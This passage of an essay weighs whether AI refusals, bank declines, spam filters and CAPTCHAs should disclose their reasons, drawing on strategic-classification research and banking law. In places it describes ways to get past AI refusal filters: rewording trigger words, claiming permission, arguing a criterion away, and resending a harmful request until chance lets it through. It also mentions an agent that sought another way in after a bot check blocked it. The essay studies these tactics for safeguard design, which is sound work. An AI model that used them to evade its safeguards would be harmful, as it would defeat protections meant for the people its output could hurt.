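The safest reason in the table is the least useful to the administrator. She has permission to guess passwords on her own network, so she learns from the fourth reason only that she needs another tool. If the word "payload" triggered the refusal by mistake, the first reason would let her fix the problem immediately.

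Cofone and Strandburg argue that fooling a system can do good when it corrects the system's mistake. By their reasoning, the administrator does nothing wrong if she replaces "payload" with a blander word and gets help the rules allow. They also say that a decision-maker who worries about gaming can invest in a better test instead of keeping a bad one secret. For the developer, this would mean checking what the script does rather than which words the request contains.

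### Publishing the rule

Strategic classification is the mathematical study of how to make decisions about people who change their behavior in response to the rule. It grew partly out of work on spam. In the version by Hardt and colleagues, a player called Jury publishes a rule *f*, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal. A player called Contestant starts with features *x* and can change them to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Contestant picks the change that gives

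max *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

Contestant gains 2 by turning a refusal into an acceptance, so it changes its features only if it loses less than 2 by doing so. Jury wants to judge people by their original features and can plan for how they will respond.

Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100, and only those who start at 50 or more will repay. Anyone can raise their score by up to 20 points with tricks such as opening an extra credit card, and will do so if it gets them a loan. If the lender publishes a cutoff of 50, everyone who starts at 30 or more gets a loan. If it publishes a cutoff of 70, only people who start at 50 or more can reach it. The lender then makes no mistakes even though everyone knows the rule, but some honest applicants have to do pointless work to qualify.

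Hardt and colleagues say secrecy is "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often learn them from decisions. But they accept that secrecy may be necessary for some problems.

The lending result depends on the lender knowing roughly how much effort or money each change takes. Rewording a sentence takes almost none. If applicants could effortlessly add 100 points, no cutoff would separate good borrowers from bad ones, and a published rule about wording would fail in the same way. The approach could work for a chatbot only if its rule depended on something an attacker can't easily change, so the rule would again have to use substantive criteria.

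Their measure of success also gives every mistake the same weight. A developer would accept many false refusals to prevent one person from making a biological weapon, but not to prevent one rude poem.

### When secrecy causes mistakes

The lender might try to do even better by setting the bar at 70 and keeping it secret. This plan fails if applicants guess even one point too low. If they guess 69, those who start between 50 and 69 raise their scores only to 69, and the lender refuses all of them, although they would all have repaid.

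Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study this problem. They define the price of opacity as

err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*)

where *f* is the real rule, *f̂* is people's guess at it, and err is the decision-maker's error rate when people respond to the second rule in the brackets. If the price is positive, secrecy causes more mistakes than openness.

They tested this on 20,222 records from the lending site Prosper, simulating applicants who learned the rule from other people's results. Secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few results, and still by about 4 when they had seen 4,096. When applicants had few results to learn from, the lender wrongly refused roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have approved had they known the rule.

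One simulated applicant would have received a loan if she had given her true details. But the lender had turned down almost everyone she knew, so she altered her details, and the lender refused her too. The administrator could make the same kind of mistake by adding that she has permission to test the network, since models in the competition data more often refused requests that included such a claim.

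Secrecy here most harms people who know few others with experience of the system. For AI refusals, an office worker using a chatbot alone probably fits that description better than an attacker who trades tips on a forum.

Secrecy doesn't always backfire. Ghalme and colleagues found that the price of opacity can be negative, for instance when enough unqualified people are rejected because they guess the rule wrong. Their lender also set its bar on the assumption that applicants would know where it was. A developer is in a similar position if it makes a filter deliberately broad because it expects honest users to reword their requests, but doesn't tell them what to reword. If it never counted on rewording, the argument against secrecy is much weaker. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) identifies a broad set of conditions under which a firm itself gains by being open.

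AI companies also change their models often, so users may be responding to an old rule. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. In the worst case, the decision-maker's mistakes can grow by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how much weight people give to older rules, so a γ of 0.9 means about ten times as many mistakes. Real users don't have an exact record of past rules, and typical results may be much better than the worst case. But old advice about getting past a chatbot's refusals circulates, and an honest user who follows it may do worse than one who has never read it.

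*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows that a decision-maker who keeps reacting to people's behavior can end up following them instead of moving first. But a company that retrains a model every few months is much slower than attackers who adapt in minutes, so the usual assumption that the company moves first is probably right here.

### Telling part of the truth

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) lets the decision-maker reveal part of the truth by ruling out some of the rules that people think it might be using. In one example, with the paper's numbers multiplied by 100, two applicants have real scores of 0 and 40. Anyone with 30 or more is qualified, but the lender has set the bar at 50. Each extra point costs an applicant 1, and a loan is worth 100. Both applicants think the bar is 10 with 20% probability,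 50 with 10% and 70 with 70%.

If the lender publishes the bar, both applicants climb to 50 and get loans, so it makes one mistake. If it stays silent, both climb to 70 to be safe, and it makes the same mistake. If it truthfully announces that the bar is not 70, the unqualified applicant thinks 10 is twice as likely as 50, decides the longer climb isn't worth it, and stops at 10. The qualified one needs only ten more points to be certain, so she climbs to 50, and the lender gets both decisions right.

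Silence can work better than partial disclosure. In another of their examples, publishing the rule gives 55% accuracy, while leaving people with their existing beliefs gives 100%.

Cohen and colleagues also prove two general results for decisions based on a single score, when the bar is at least as strict as it should be. Publishing the full rule leads to no more false refusals than any partial disclosure, and saying nothing leads to no more wrong approvals than publishing the full rule. Developers therefore have a reason to be open if they care mainly about honest users, and a reason to stay quiet if they care mainly about stopping attackers.

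The model's weakest assumption for a chatbot is that each person gets one attempt. In the example, the unqualified applicant fails because he stops at 10. If he could try again a few seconds later, he would learn from the refusal that the bar was 50 and reach it. The model also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs, but an attacker may have studied the filter for weeks. Partial disclosure would work best where attempts are scarce or expensive.

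### When gaming justifies secrecy

Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, contrasts two popular security sayings that seem to conflict, "no security through obscurity" and the military warning that "loose lips sink ships". His model compares how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. A hidden defence works best against a first attack and loses its value when attackers can strike repeatedly, learn from each attempt and tell one another what they found. Attackers can usually do all three with a public chatbot, which weakens the case for secrecy. They can do much less if the company limits attempts and closes suspicious accounts.

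Bambauer and Zarsky don't take a side in the legal debate. They say that gaming gives people some control over how others judge them, but usually makes decisions less accurate and wastes effort on both sides. It also favours people with time, information and few scruples about lying. An intruder will readily claim to own a network, while an honest consultant with only verbal permission may hesitate to say she has it in writing. They also describe countermoves other than secrecy. A designer can collect more data, make the system more complex, change it often or rely on features that people can't easily alter.

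Cofone and Strandburg are more sceptical of secrecy. They argue that disclosure causes harmful gaming only under fairly narrow conditions. People must be able to change the feature the decision relies on, which may mean changing several features together, and the change must be worth making. The disclosure must tell them something that wasn't already obvious. The change must also get them a decision they don't deserve. Someone who starts paying her debts on time after learning that lenders value prompt payment has responded strategically, but this isn't harmful gaming because she has also become a better borrower.

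They recommend deciding separately whether to disclose each piece of information. A decision-maker can usually reveal what it is trying to predict, since people can't change that. It can often also reveal which features it uses without revealing how much weight it gives each one. For an AI refusal, this would normally favour stating the ground for refusing.

Some of their reassurance doesn't apply to chatbots. They expect decision-makers to get much of their data from third parties, which makes it hard to falsify, but a chatbot often has only what the user typed. They also expect complexity to protect a system, because people won't know how its features combine. But an attacker who can test hundreds of versions of a request only needs to know which one works, not how the features combine.

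Companies may also have commercial reasons for secrecy. In NYU Law's *Inner Workings*, Strandburg recalls a feeling that "sometimes this gaming argument was being used as an excuse" to avoid a debate about trade secrets. A company's claim that a reason would help attackers is easier to believe if the company can describe how an attacker would use that reason.

### Rules that are fuzzy and open to argument

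All the formal models assume a rule that gives a definite answer, or at least a definite probability, for each set of features. A language model's rule is less definite. The competition data suggested that there may be no list of triggers to publish or hide, and that the same request may fail once and succeed the next time.

This randomness makes each answer less informative. If one answer in ten were wrong in the 64-feature example, information theory implies that an attacker would need about 29 attempts instead of 16 to identify the triggers reliably. The administrator would need about 11 instead of 6, and she is much more likely to give up.

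Randomness also lets an attacker succeed without knowing why a request was refused. If a harmful request has a 5% chance of getting through each time, and each attempt is independent, sending the same request 50 times gives him a 92% chance of at least one success. Limiting attempts or using a filter that responds consistently prevents this, but hiding the trigger doesn't.

Strategic classification also assumes that people change their features while the rule stays the same. An applicant can open another credit card, but she can't change the lender's formula by arguing that her income shouldn't matter. With a language model, a user can try to argue that a criterion shouldn't apply. If the assistant says that it won't write a script that guesses passwords, an intruder may reply that the devices are his, that the script is for a novel, or that refusing would leave a hospital exposed. He knows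 which point to argue because the assistant gave its reason. If the model gives in, he has met the criterion with words alone, so it was a proxy even though it looked substantive.

Finding out how often this happens will take experiments with real models and AI agents. The risk should be smaller when a separate guardrail inspects the finished script and ignores the user's arguments. Even an intruder who knew the rule exactly would still have to remove the password guessing or disguise it in the code.

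## When do banks explain a decline?

Banks also refuse both honest customers and criminals, and how much they explain depends on what they are refusing. A US lender must give specific reasons for turning down a loan, but a bank can decline a card payment with a code that gives no reason. A bank that reports a customer to the authorities as suspicious must keep the report secret. In the UK, rules that took effect in 2026 require banks to explain many account closures, though not when they suspect serious crime.

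### A declined card payment

Suppose the network administrator tries to buy device-management software online and her card fails. The shop sent her details to a payment processor, which passed them through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuer, the bank that gave her the card. According to *Card declines*, a guide from the large payment processor Stripe, the issuer's automated systems decide using signals such as her spending habits, her balance and the card details she typed. If they decline the payment, the issuer's reply includes a field with a code for the reason, according to Mastercard's *Network Response Codes*. The processor passes some of this information to the shop, and the shop decides what to tell her.

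Some decline codes identify the problem. Code 51 means the account has too little money, 54 means the card has expired, and 43 means its owner has reported it stolen. Code 05, "do not honor", means the issuer declined without giving a specific reason, according to Stripe's *Credit card declines*.

Issuers use vague codes for different problems. Antom's *What a generic authorisation decline means in payments* lists suspected fraud, limits on the customer's account, blanket bans on some kinds of business, and temporary technical faults. When issuers suspect fraud, they may stay vague so that fraudsters don't learn what triggers the checks. Electronic Payments International, a trade publication, describes suspicious activity as the most appropriate use of code 05, a generic decline code. But if issuers used the code only for that, anyone who received it would know that the issuer suspected fraud.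 Issuers also send it for ordinary failures, which hides the suspicion but leaves honest customers with ordinary problems without a reason too.

Miller (2021), in *Issuer Decline Response Codes*, put the vague code "do not honor" at close to 50% of decline responses worldwide and sometimes more than 60% in the US. Some banks used it for more than 90% of their declines. Miller worked for Braintree, a payment company with an interest in clearer codes, and the figures predate most of the card networks' efforts to reduce the use of vague codes.

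### What the shop tells the customer

The shop often knows more than it should pass on. Stripe advises shops on what to do about each of its decline codes, including these:

| What went wrong | What the customer should hear |
|---|---|
| The card has expired | Use another card |
| The security code is wrong | Try again with the correct code |
| The account has too little money | Pay another way |
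| The issuer gave no reason | Contact the issuer |
| The owner has reported the card lost or stolen | The same as when the issuer gave no reason |
| Stripe suspects fraud | The same as when the issuer gave no reason |

A thief who learns that the owner has reported the card will probably throw it away and try another. After a generic decline, he can't tell whether the owner has noticed the theft or the bank's computers are down. An owner who reported her card lost and then found it can phone the bank and learn why her payment failed. The thief could phone too, but he would first have to convince the bank that he was the owner.

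Other companies tell customers less. Adyen's *Refusal reasons* instructs shops not to show shoppers any details of a refusal, "to prevent malicious use". Cartloom's *Credit Card Errors and Order Blocking* explains that the shop platform gives customers a generic error even when the problem is a mismatched address, because scammers use details about declines to test stolen card numbers. The shop owner can still see the full reason and help a customer who gets in touch.

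A message that says which detail was mistyped lets a thief guess one detail at a time, like the user who guesses a secret instruction word by word. Suppose he has a card number but not the expiry date or the three-digit security code. If the card expires within five years, there are 60 possible dates and 1,000 possible codes, or 60,000 combinations. If the shop reports a wrong date and a wrong code separately, he needs at most 1,060 attempts instead of 60,000.

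Cartloom also automatically blocks buyers who fail several times in quick succession. A shop with such a limit can more safely tell the administrator that she mistyped her security code, although a thief may spread his guesses over many shops.

### Visa's limit on vague codes

In *New Rules and Fees to Enhance Ecosystem Risk Performance* (2019), a bulletin for Latin America and the Caribbean, Visa objected that many issuers used a single code for every decline. Shops couldn't tell a low-risk failure, such as a lack of funds, from a blocked card, so they retried payments with little idea whether they would succeed. According to Visa, this raised costs, confused consumers and damaged fraud detection. Vague refusals can therefore weaken security, because honest retries make suspicious ones harder to spot.

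Visa also complained that some shops and their banks changed details of a payment after a decline to look for a gap in the issuer's controls. A shop that doesn't know why a payment failed has a reason to experiment, though Visa didn't blame vague codes for the practice.

Visa sorted the codes into four groups. The first three mean, in order, that the issuer will never approve the payment, can't approve it at the moment, or can't approve it with the details given. The fourth is for generic codes, and issuers may use it for no more than 5% of their declines. Above that limit, Visa charges them 10 cents for each domestic decline and 25 cents for each international one. Shops' banks pay the same fees for probing: retrying a payment in the first group, retrying others too often, or changing the details after a decline.

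The rules also require issuers to send the code that most accurately reflects the reason for the decline. *Changes to Visa response codes* (2026), a notice to shops, reports that in October 2025 Visa began changing the specific code "transaction not permitted to cardholder" to "do not honor" when issuers sent it. According to TabaPay's *Visa Response Code Updates*, Visa is trying to reduce incorrect codes, and since April 25, 2026 it has counted the codes it reclassifies towards an issuer's generic total. An issuer therefore can't avoid the fee by choosing a specific reason at random.

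Mastercard instead gives shops a vaguer reason but clearer advice. It merges several specific codes, including the one for stolen cards, into broad groups such as "Fraud/Security", according to TabaPay's *Mastercard Merchant Advice Code (MAC)*. A second code gives advice on what to do next. In Kalixa's *MasterCard Decline Reason Code Service*, the advice for a "Fraud/Security" decline may be to stop trying, to try later, or to check the card details and ask the customer to authenticate the payment, for example by confirming it in her banking app.

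Telling someone how to get past a decline is safest when only the right person can follow the advice. Advice to authenticate is useful to an honest customer and nearly useless to a thief, who learns exactly what the bank requires but can't provide it without the customer's phone or banking password. The table of Stripe's advice has a similar pattern. Someone holding the card can read the correct security code off the back, while someone who bought only the number has to guess.

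### A denied loan

US lenders have to explain much more when they refuse credit. The rules are in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a denial. It sets no fixed number of reasons but discourages giving more than four.

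The reasons a bank gives for a decline must be specific. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the regulation, which rules out saying that the decision was based on the lender's "internal standards or policies" or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. An AI refusal that says "My guidelines won't allow this" would also be too vague by this standard.

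But a lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant learns which fact to check, and can object if the lender has the wrong address history, but she doesn't learn how many years would have been enough. The counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed would tell her, but it would also reveal more about the lender's thresholds.

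A lender may also give its reasons in two stages. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that the lender has 30 days to send either the reasons or a notice that the applicant can ask for them. An AI developer could similarly keep the first refusal short and give the reason to anyone who asks, although an attacker would ask every time.

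Lenders owe these reasons even when an algorithm decides. The CFPB issued guidance on complex algorithms in 2022, and its position, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault, is that a lender can't excuse itself by saying that its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". In 2023, the bureau issued guidance on lenders' use of sample forms. It withdrew both documents, along with dozens of others, on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

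The withdrawal didn't repeal Regulation B. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the notice didn't question the documents' content or conclusions. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau as saying that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that it would not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime. A lender with an opaque algorithm still has to give specific reasons, but it has less official guidance on what counts as a specific reason, and perhaps less fear of being caught if it doesn't give one.

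Lenders can be this open partly because they check what applicants tell them. An applicant who learns that her income was too low can't get the loan just by claiming a higher one, because the lender can ask for her payslips. A chatbot usually has no way to check what a user tells it.

### When a bank suspects a crime

A US bank that suspects a crime such as money laundering may have to file a suspicious activity report with the authorities. The bank must not tell the customer about the report or disclose anything that would reveal its existence. The ban covers only this information, though banks have often taken it to mean that they should say almost nothing.

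In September 2026, FinCEN (the US Treasury's financial crimes unit) and four US banking regulators issued the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*, which confirms that banks may discuss the facts behind a suspicious activity report with customers. They can name the dates, amounts and parties of a suspicious payment, ask where the money came from, and tell a customer that they are closing her account over suspected fraud. They can also warn her that someone may be using her to move stolen money.

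A customer who knows the rules may guess from these facts that the bank has reported her. FinCEN accepts this, and doesn't count the underlying facts alone as revealing the report. Banks must keep the report's existence secret, but the rule doesn't require them to deceive customers about the underlying facts. OpenAI takes a stricter view of secrecy, and in rare cases lets a model lie to stop a user confirming a guess.

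FinCEN gives three reasons for the secrecy: disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from filing reports, and endanger the people who file them. None of these is a reason to hide from the administrator which payment caused the problem. Likewise, an AI company that reports a user to the police could keep the report confidential and still tell the user which requests led it to close the account.

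The law didn't change in September 2026, so banks could have been this open before. Subject to Inquiry's *Talk to Your Customers* (2026), a legal commentary, concludes that banks can likely say more than some of them had thought. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FinCEN Clarifies That Banks May Discuss Fraud and Account Closures* (2026) says the agencies apparently issued the clarification because they saw unnecessary confusion. Banks can still choose whether to explain a closure, but Pratt (2026) argues in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* that regulators should require them to.

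UK law has a similar offence, called tipping off. Under the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, people working in banks and certain other businesses can go to prison for up to two years if they reveal that someone has made a report or that an investigation is under way or planned. The offence applies only if the disclosure is likely to harm an investigation. As worded, the Act doesn't stop a bank from discussing the suspicious payment itself.

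But the offence is broad enough to make people nervous. In *R v Osmond* (2026), a solicitor had told a client that investigators were asking about a London property deal and discussed with him how to answer their questions. The Court of Appeal dismissed the solicitor's appeal and confirmed that prosecutors don't have to prove actual harm to the investigation. According to Burges Salmon's *Court of Appeal clarifies scope of POCA “tipping off” offence*, they don't have to prove intent or recklessness either. Osmond, who had also forged a letter, did far more than a bank clerk who explains a blocked payment. Still, a clerk risks little by staying silent, so the possibility of being prosecuted for saying too much will probably stop them from explaining.

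### Closing an account in the UK

Until recently, the UK's general rules on payment services didn't require banks to give a reason for closing an account. They do now, for contracts that began on or after April 28, 2026. Under HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, the bank must normally give 90 days' notice and an explanation "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand the closure. It must also tell the customer how to complain. The main exceptions depend on why the bank is closing the account:

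| Why the bank is closing the account | Must it explain? | Must it give 90 days' notice? |
|---|---|---|
| It no longer wants the customer for commercial reasons | Yes | Yes |
| It considers that the customer committed a harassment or similar offence against staff | Yes | No |
| The customer gave false information, without which the bank would have refused the account | Yes | No |
| It can't complete the customer checks that money-laundering law requires | No | No |
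| It has reasonable grounds to suspect use of the account in serious crime | No | No |

The second and third rows show that a bank can act quickly and still give a reason. It may want an abusive customer gone at once, but it loses nothing by telling him why. An AI company that needs to suspend an account immediately could likewise cut off access first and send the reason promptly afterwards.

HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) explains that an earlier draft of the exception for serious crime required banks to have a reasonable belief that the customer was involved in it. Financial firms objected that this was too hard to meet, and the Treasury lowered the requirement to reasonable suspicion. Any other legal duty, including the ban on tipping off, also overrides the duty to explain.

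These exceptions could cover a large share of closures. UK banks closed 453,230 accounts in 2025, about ten times as many as in 2016–17, and mostly cited "financial crime reasons", according to freedom-of-information figures reported in *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down* (O'Donnell, 2026). Some of those reasons may fall short of serious crime, so the exceptions may not cover all of these closures. But the customers most likely to lose their accounts may also be the least likely to get an explanation. Customers with older contracts don't get the new right.

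### What unexplained closures do to customers

The Treasury found that customers were unlikely to understand why a bank was closing their account, and that people and businesses could struggle to find another account in time. It expects the new rules to cost payment firms £76.1 million over ten years. It put no monetary value on the benefits to customers, so its figures don't show whether the explanations are worth the cost.

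Complaints give some idea of how often account closures go wrong. Today in the Markets' *‘Debanking’ complaints to UK financial ombudsman surge* reports that people and businesses made almost 3,900 complaints about closures to the Financial Ombudsman Service in one year, 44% more than the year before. The service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms for free, ruled for the customer in 36% of cases.

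That doesn't mean 36% of closures were mistakes, because people with stronger cases are more likely to complain, and the ombudsman can uphold a complaint about how a bank handled a justified closure. The 3,900 complaints would be only about 1% of the 408,000 closures in 2023–24, but banks' silence about their reasons probably also keeps the number of complaints down.

Two Financial Ombudsman Service cases show what customers experience when a bank doesn't explain its decision. In *DRN-6033588*, Barclays closed a man's accounts immediately in May 2025, when his current account held just over £10. He went to a branch more than once to ask why and to get his money. In *DRN-6030138*, another Barclays customer said she was embarrassed and lost income because she had to collect cash from a branch. The bank replied that its terms didn't require it to give reasons.

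When a bank gives no reason, customers also come up with their own. A company in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6144994* complained that HSBC had closed its account because of unlawfully shared information about an old conviction. HSBC answered that it had acted within its terms. If HSBC had told the company the true reason, that might have settled the complaint.

A customer who appeals may not get the account back. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5811605*, the ombudsman explains that banks can generally choose their customers, and the service won't usually intervene if the bank's decision was fair, lawful and within the account's terms. But the service can look into the bank's reasons, which gives the customer an independent check that most refused AI users don't have.

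### How far the comparison with AI holds

Losing an account is far worse for a customer than a failed purchase, but a bank that suspects serious crime does not have to explain why it closed the account. Putting suspicion ahead of the customer's loss is easier to defend for a bank, which may have years of payments to support its suspicion, than for a filter that has seen one request for a password-testing script.

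Banks and AI companies both tell intermediaries more than they tell the public. A shop sees the decline code, much as a developer who builds on Anthropic's models sees the category of a refusal. But the shop and the thief are usually different people, whereas an attacker can sign up as a developer and read the category himself. AI companies that want to tell developers more than users therefore need to know who their developers are.

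The largest difference is that a bank customer can follow up on a vague refusal, while a chatbot user often has nobody to call. The administrator's bank knows who she is, and after a generic decline she can phone someone who can check her identity, look up the cause and perhaps let the payment through. That makes the short message tolerable, but only if the staff are willing to explain, which they were not for the man with £10.

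A bank also often has a definite reason to give, such as a record that the owner reported the card stolen. A language model often has no such record to check. Users can also argue with a model, whereas they can't talk a bank into accepting a wrong PIN.

Some banking practices would still transfer well. AI companies could copy the request to authenticate by telling a refused security worker how to verify her identity and work, which Anthropic and OpenAI already let some users do. They could also adopt something like Visa's 5% limit on generic codes. They would then also need Visa's rule that the stated reason must be the most accurate one available, because otherwise models could meet the limit by making up reasons.

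## Why do spam filters and CAPTCHAs say so little?

Spam filters and CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to tell people from programs, often screen strangers, whereas a bank usually knows whose payment it is declining. Many of those strangers are programs that can try thousands of times, so the companies running these systems have good reason to worry about what the programs could learn from each refusal. They still disclose some reasons. Google, for example, tells a sender exactly which authentication check a message failed, but not which words made it look like spam.

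### Three fates of a suspect email

When one mail server passes a message to another, the receiving server answers with a three-digit code. A code starting with 2 means that it has accepted the message, 4 means a temporary failure, and 5 means a permanent one. If the message looks like spam, the receiving server has three options:

| What the server does | What the sender learns | What the recipient learns |
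|---|---|---|
| Rejects the message | That it failed, with a code and usually a sentence of explanation | Nothing |
| Accepts it and puts it in the spam folder | Nothing, because the reply is the same as for any delivered message | That it arrived, if she checks the folder |
| Accepts it and deletes it | Nothing, for the same reason | Nothing |

The spam folder hides the refusal from the sender but lets the recipient overrule it. AI refusals have no such safeguard, because the asker would also have been the recipient. A spammer can find out where his messages land by opening an account with the same provider and emailing himself. An honest sender could do this too, but probably wouldn't think of it.

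Silently deleting a message is a hidden refusal. If the network administrator emails a supplier to accept a quote and the supplier's server deletes the message, she waits for a delivery while the supplier assumes she has gone elsewhere. *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008), the technical standard for passing mail between servers, accepts that servers sometimes do this but calls it "extremely dangerous" because it could undermine confidence in email as a whole. The standard limits silent deletion to cases of very high confidence that a message is seriously fraudulent or otherwise inappropriate.

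Apart from the risk of helping spammers, mail servers have reason to stay silent because spammers often forge the sender's address. If a server accepts a message and later sends back a failure notice, the notice may go to an innocent person. The IETF's *RFC 5429*, a standard for mail-filtering scripts, therefore encourages servers to reject a message while the sending server is still connected, and lets them drop the notice if the message is probably spam.

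### What Google tells bulk senders

Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to authenticate their mail, avoid sending unwanted mail and make it easy to unsubscribe. At first it returned temporary errors, so that senders could fix their mail and try again. In April 2024 it began gradually rejecting mail that broke the rules. It stepped up temporary and permanent rejections in November 2025, although Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) points out that the requirements hadn't changed.

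The replies listed in Google's *Gmail SMTP errors and codes* vary a lot in how much they reveal:

| Problem | What Gmail tells the sender |
|---|---|
| The message failed an authentication check | Which check failed, and where to find instructions for fixing it |
| The sender has a bad record | That the domain or server has a "very low reputation", but not what caused it |
| The content looks like spam | That the content or links look suspicious, but not which ones |

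Suppose the administrator moves her company's newsletter to a new mail server and forgets to update the company's SPF record, the public list of servers allowed to send mail for its domain. Gmail's reply names SPF and the address of the server that failed the check, so she can fix the problem quickly. If Gmail blocks the newsletter because of its wording, she has to guess what to change.

Google is partly open about how it handles spam complaints. In its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, it says senders should keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. At 5,000 messages a day, 0.3% is 15 complaints. Senders can follow their rate on a Google dashboard, but Google's list of codes for broken requirements has none for exceeding the limit. Bulk senders above 0.3% lose access to Google's help with delivery problems until they have stayed below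 it for seven days in a row.

Google can safely publish these requirements because complying with them doesn't help a spammer much. A spammer can authenticate his mail as easily as the administrator can, but doing so ties the mail to a domain, and Google can block everything from that domain once recipients complain. The spammer could dilute his complaint rate by writing to mailboxes he controls, but he would need more than 300 such messages to offset each complaint. Rewording a message takes almost no effort, so Google has much more reason to keep quiet about how it judges content.

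### How much spammers learn without a reason

Researchers began studying this problem formally about twenty years ago. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer looks for the smallest changes that will get a message through, and the filter's designer tries to anticipate them. They assumed that each side knew a great deal about the other. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied an attacker who can only submit messages and see whether the filter accepts them. They proved that if the filter simply adds up a score for each word, the attacker can find a disguise with at most twice as many word changes as necessary in a manageable number of attempts.

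In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek tested how much a filter's bare yes or no helps an attacker. They added harmless words to spam that two kinds of filter had blocked. Without feedback, an attacker had to add up to 150 words per message to get half of the spam through. If he could send test messages first, 30 words were enough, even though he learned only whether the filter blocked each test.

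*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson et al., 2012) extended the theory to a broader family of filters and showed that an attacker can find a nearly optimal disguise without working out the filter's whole rule. Keeping that rule secret therefore protects less than it seems. But all this work assumes that test messages cost little. A spammer who ruins a domain's reputation with each batch of tests has to keep buying new domains, which is another reason for Google to insist on authentication.

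### From puzzles to scores

Early CAPTCHAs asked visitors to type distorted letters. Their inventors put "Public" in the name (Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart) because they wanted the test to stay hard even for someone who knew exactly how it worked. A visitor who failed also knew roughly why, since she had misread the letters.

Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely used service, gradually moved away from puzzles. Version 2 showed a box labelled "I'm not a robot", collected data about the visitor's browser and behavior, and gave a puzzle only to some visitors. Version 3, released in 2018, has no puzzle and gives the website a risk score. *Broken Gates* (2026) found version 3 on 24,073 sites, or 67% of the CAPTCHA installations it detected, compared with 25% for version 2. Google has since combined the two under the name Fraud Defense. Cloudflare's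 rival service, Turnstile, also runs most of its checks in the background.

This change made secrecy more important. Knowing that a puzzle uses distorted letters doesn't make them easier to read. But a score is based on signs such as unusual traffic or an odd browser, and an attacker who knows the signs may be able to write a program that imitates an ordinary visitor.

The website's operator learns more than the visitor does. According to Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites*, reCAPTCHA scores have 11 levels, from 0.0 for high risk to 1.0 for low risk. Operators who haven't added a billing account get only four of the levels and no reason codes. Those who have added one may receive one of five codes, such as "TOO_MUCH_TRAFFIC", and enterprise subscribers get more detailed codes, which Google explains only on request.

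Even these reasons can be hard to use. The code "UNEXPECTED_ENVIRONMENT" means the visit came from "an illegitimate environment". In *Conditions Leading to riskAnalysis.reason Being UNEXPECTED_ENVIRONMENT* (cc-harashima, 2026), a user of Google's security forum asked what makes an environment illegitimate, after seeing the code for some visits to a site but not others. An operator who doesn't understand the reason can't help a visitor who complains.

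Cloudflare's *Error codes* follow the same pattern as Gmail's replies. Operators get a specific code if they have set up Turnstile incorrectly or the visitor's clock is wrong. If Turnstile detects bot-like behavior, they get only a code for "generic challenge failure".

### What the visitor sees

The operator decides what to tell the visitor. Cloudflare's sample code for websites answers every failed check with the single word "forbidden". Google goes further and suggests that sites sometimes mislead the visitor. Criminals often test stolen passwords by trying them on many sites, and Google Cloud's *Best practices for protection from automated threats* gives this sample policy for such attacks:

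| Score | What the site does | What the visitor learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Says that the password is incorrect | Something that may be false |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Asks for further proof of identity by email or text message | That the site wants more proof |
| Above 0.5 | Lets her proceed | Nothing unusual |

The false message works well against a criminal, who may throw away a stolen password that was correct. But it would also mislead the administrator if her browser scored 0.0. She would reset her password, try the new one, and get the same message. The policy limits this harm by using the false message only at the lowest score, much as the mail standard reserves silent deletion for near-certain cases. Still, a low score doesn't prove that someone is an attacker, and a legitimate user with an unusual browser may get one every time.

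Google recommends letting the payment for a suspicious purchase seem to succeed and cancelling it later, "to avoid tipping off the attacker". Because the refusal is delayed, an honest customer buying concert tickets might not find out until the concert has sold out.

AI agents can run into silent refusals too. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) reports that when Turnstile denied ChatGPT Agent access in tests, it never displayed a refusal and left the page in a checking state. The agent either gave up or looked for another way in. A clear refusal might have prompted it to ask its user for help.

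### The cost of blocking the wrong people

CAPTCHAs annoy most people but can shut disabled people out completely. W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft from the organization that sets web standards, explains that visual puzzles require blind and dyslexic people to do what they are least able to do, and that audio versions do the same to deaf people. People who are both deaf and blind may have no usable option.

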